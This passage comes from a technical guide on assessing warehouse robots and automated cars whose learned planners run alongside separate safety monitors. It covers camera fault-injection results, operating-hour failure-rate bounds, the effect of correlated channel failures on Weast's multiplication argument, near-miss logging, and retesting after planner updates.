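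On a real arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten normal trials, in nine with the scene camera blacked out and in five with it frozen. It failed every trial with a wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera blacked out, the robot touched something it should not have, so the assessor should log contacts and forces as well as task success. These experiments tested only planners, so an assessor must also test the monitor's response.

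Researchers have run larger campaigns on cars. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) offers a template for a camera test plan. It covers 17 failure configurations, with 150 simulated drives for each, and compares them with the same 150 drives without a fault. Sensor fusion does not necessarily mask such faults. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), light scattered inside the camera led to about 33 safety violations by Baidu's Apollo driving software, and faulty lidar lines led to about 51. Mist led to almost none, so a campaign limited to bad weather would have missed the worst cases.

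The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used machine learning to pick the situations and faults most likely to endanger a car running NVIDIA's or Baidu's software. They found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. Finding no safety-critical faults through random injection is therefore weak evidence of independence. On the warehouse arm, the assessor should trigger faults as the base approaches the dummy, as the arm swings out and as the planner turns the wrist camera away.

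*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) comes with an open toolkit of 94 fault routines for camera, lidar and radar data, each at four levels of severity. An assessor could use it to corrupt a recording and feed the corrupted data to both the planner and the monitor. This tests detection but not stopping, because a recording does not change when the robot brakes.

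### Hours of operation without a joint failure

Forced faults cannot cover causes that nobody listed, so the assessor may also want evidence from ordinary operation. If joint failures occur at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* is about 3, so *T* hours without a joint failure support a claim that the rate is below 3/*T*.

A claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore needs about 3 × 10⁷ hours of operation, or 3.4 years for 1,000 robots running continuously. At 5,000 working hours a year, the same fleet would need six years. If the planner and a safety function failed together once in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

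Frequent updates make a low failure rate harder to demonstrate from operating hours. If the planner changes every month, 1,000 robots running continuously collect 730,000 hours on each version, which supports a claimed failure rate no lower than about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 band. Combining hours from several versions assumes that the updates did not change the rate, but the assessor is trying to find out whether they did. Most joint failures also go undetected because the aisle is usually empty when they happen.

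### Multiplying the rates of separately tested channels

Developers of automated cars face the same burden, and some propose to avoid it by testing each channel alone. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), writing for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, sets a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10⁷ hours, which no fleet could demonstrate directly. He takes a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel that each fail once in 10⁴ hours and multiplies the figures to get one failure of both in 10⁸ hours. He estimates that 100 vehicles could demonstrate the rate for one channel in a few months. Mobileye adds that a system that fuses its sensors early would need far longer validation and would have to repeat it after every software update.

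Weast's multiplication assumes that the durations of the two failures add up to one hour. Two independent failures overlap at a rate of λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are their durations. If each failure lasts a second, they overlap far less often than he claims. If each goes unnoticed for a day, as a knocked sensor might, the rate is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 48 times his figure.

Gottschalk and colleagues raise the larger objection, which concerns independence itself. For two channels that each fail with a small probability *p*, the correlation formula given earlier reduces to about ρ*p* + *p*². For Weast's channels, where *p* is 10⁻⁴ in any hour, this is about 10⁻⁴ρ + 10⁻⁸.

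| Correlation ρ | Joint failures per hour | Average hours between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |

Weast's pair misses his target once the correlation exceeds about 0.0009. Correlation also reduces the saving in test data. If ρ*p* dominates, separate testing reduces the data needed by a factor of at most 1/ρ, which is 100 at a correlation of 0.01. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, a direct test of a car's perception needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would cut this to 52 million, but channels with a correlation of 0.01 would need about 37 billion. An assessor can't simply measure ρ first and then multiply, because proving a low correlation also takes a lot of data.

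Defenders of multiplying the channels' failure rates can reply that these researchers measured correlations between small image classifiers, not between a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not directly apply to such sensors. Neither side has published the correlation between those two channels for detecting people in front of a real vehicle. Until someone measures it, separate tests can show that a channel is bad, but multiplying two good results gives only a best-case estimate of how often both channels fail together.

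### Estimating correlation from near misses

A fleet produces many more encounters in which only the planner or only the safety function fails than encounters in which both fail. Twenty warehouse robots could log a million encounters with people in a year if each ran for 5,000 hours and had ten encounters an hour.

| | Monitor detects the person in time | Monitor misses the person |
|---|---|---|
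| Planner avoids the person | 998,025 | 975 |
| Planner drives towards the person | 975 | 25 |

If the planner and the monitor each fail 1,000 times in a million trials, independence predicts one joint failure. If the log shows 25, the correlation is ρ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻³ = 0.024. Even with no joint failures in the log, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the joint failure rate would be about three per million, which would still allow a correlation of about 0.002.

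The bottom right cell is difficult to fill in because neither system logs anything when both miss a worker. An analyst could estimate the missing number from the other three cells, but the standard method assumes that the two systems fail independently. The robot therefore needs a third way to detect workers, such as a ceiling camera whose recordings people review at random, or a floor mat in one aisle.

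An analyst can find a shared weakness without seeing a joint failure, by looking at encounters in which only one system failed. Suppose 1 per cent of the million encounters happen in low sun, and half of each system's failures occur there. Each system then fails in about 5 per cent of low-sun encounters. If the two systems fail independently of each other in low sun, the expected number of joint failures there is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25. The true number is probably higher, as with the earlier estimates by class of scene.

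The log needs fixed rules, or the counts mean little:

- Count a detection only if it came early enough for the robot to stop. Terrosi and colleagues based their two-second limit on the car's top speed, reaction time and braking distance.
- Count the planner as failing if it was still commanding motion towards the person at that deadline, even though the monitor then stopped the robot.
- Match failures by encounter. An accident happens only when both systems mishandle the same instance of a hazard, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) points out.
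- Count each approach once. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) warns that successive frames of sensor data are not independent, so 50 images of one worker are not 50 tests.

The robot should also record the state of the shared parts around each near miss so that engineers can trace the cause. *Physical AI* lists suitable signals, including the share of saturated pixels, dropped frames, chip temperature, missed deadlines, the age of each command, differences between time stamps and the supply voltage.

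### How a new planner reopens the analysis

A new planner can invalidate earlier test results even if the safety function is unchanged. It makes different errors, so the monitor misses a different share of them, as in the driving simulations described earlier. It may also slow the monitor by loading the processor or memory differently, and it may add shared parts, such as a pretrained network that the monitor's detector also uses.

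It can also respond differently to the same hardware fault. Cui and colleagues ran 881,500 simulated episodes with nine planners, changing one part of the robot's set-up at a time. The table shows success rates for three of the planners, averaged over all tasks and five levels of severity.

| Planner | No fault | Scene camera twisted | Camera-to-arm calibration wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 98% | 33% | 97% |
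| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 70% | 67% |
| OFT-Plus | 97% | 87% | 66% |

Replacing OpenVLA-OFT with X-VLA would nearly eliminate the effect of one fault and greatly increase the effect of another. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but extra training on altered scenes, which helped with the twisted camera but not with the calibration error, which leaves the image unchanged. Removing an input can also make a fault worse. Suh and colleagues found that when the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped its object in 4 per cent of episodes if it received the arm's current position, and in 29 per cent if it had been trained without that input.

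Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the whole architecture needs a joint assessment whenever the learned component changes. This takes a lot of work, and a team that retrains weekly will be tempted to skip it. A checklist can limit the work to what the update could have affected.

| Update | What may change | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Planner retrained, same design and inputs | Its errors and its response to faults | Monitor's miss rate on the new planner's errors; forced camera and calibration faults |
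| Larger or different planner | Also processor load, heat and power | The above, plus the interference and temperature tests |
| Planner gains an input or a pretrained network | Shared parts | Revised inventory; a forced fault for each new row; shared misses if the monitor uses the same network |
| Monitor's detector retrained | Every figure for missed people | Full detection tests; comparison with the planner's misses; a new near-miss count |
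| Driver, operating system or hypervisor | Timing, memory protection, handling of lost data | Interference tests; frozen frames; clock and reset faults |
| Camera, lens or mount replaced | View and calibration | Check against a target at a known distance; blocked and frozen camera |
| Speed limit, time limit or alarm threshold | Stopping distance, missed people | New separation distance; measured stops at full load |
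| Gripper, load or site | Braking, hidden areas, lighting | Braking tests; dummy encounters with the new load and at the site's worst time of day |

Each test report should list the exact versions of the planner, monitor, drivers and settings tested, because a later change to any of them may invalidate the result.

When comparing versions, the team should look at the danger that remains with the monitor running. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates this residual hazard from the safety gain, the improvement the monitor adds, and from the loss of availability. Safety gain alone can be misleading. In a simulated car, it fell from 0.70 crashes prevented per kilometre with the least trained controller to 0.24 with the most trained, although the car had become safer.

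A trial release on a few robots catches only gross errors. If ten robots run for a week without a joint failure, that shows only that the rate is below about one per 560 hours, a bound far too high to support any SIL.

The team can reduce retesting by collecting as much evidence as possible without the planner. For layout C, a script can drive the robot at the dummy from every direction, at every permitted speed and with every load. If the drives enforce the speed limit, a new planner cannot change the outcome of an encounter that the script has covered, but it can change how often the robot meets the cases that the scanner failed, such as a worker stepping out from behind a shelf inside the braking distance. Those cases need retesting with each new planner, unless the designer removes them by lowering the speed limit near the ends of shelves.
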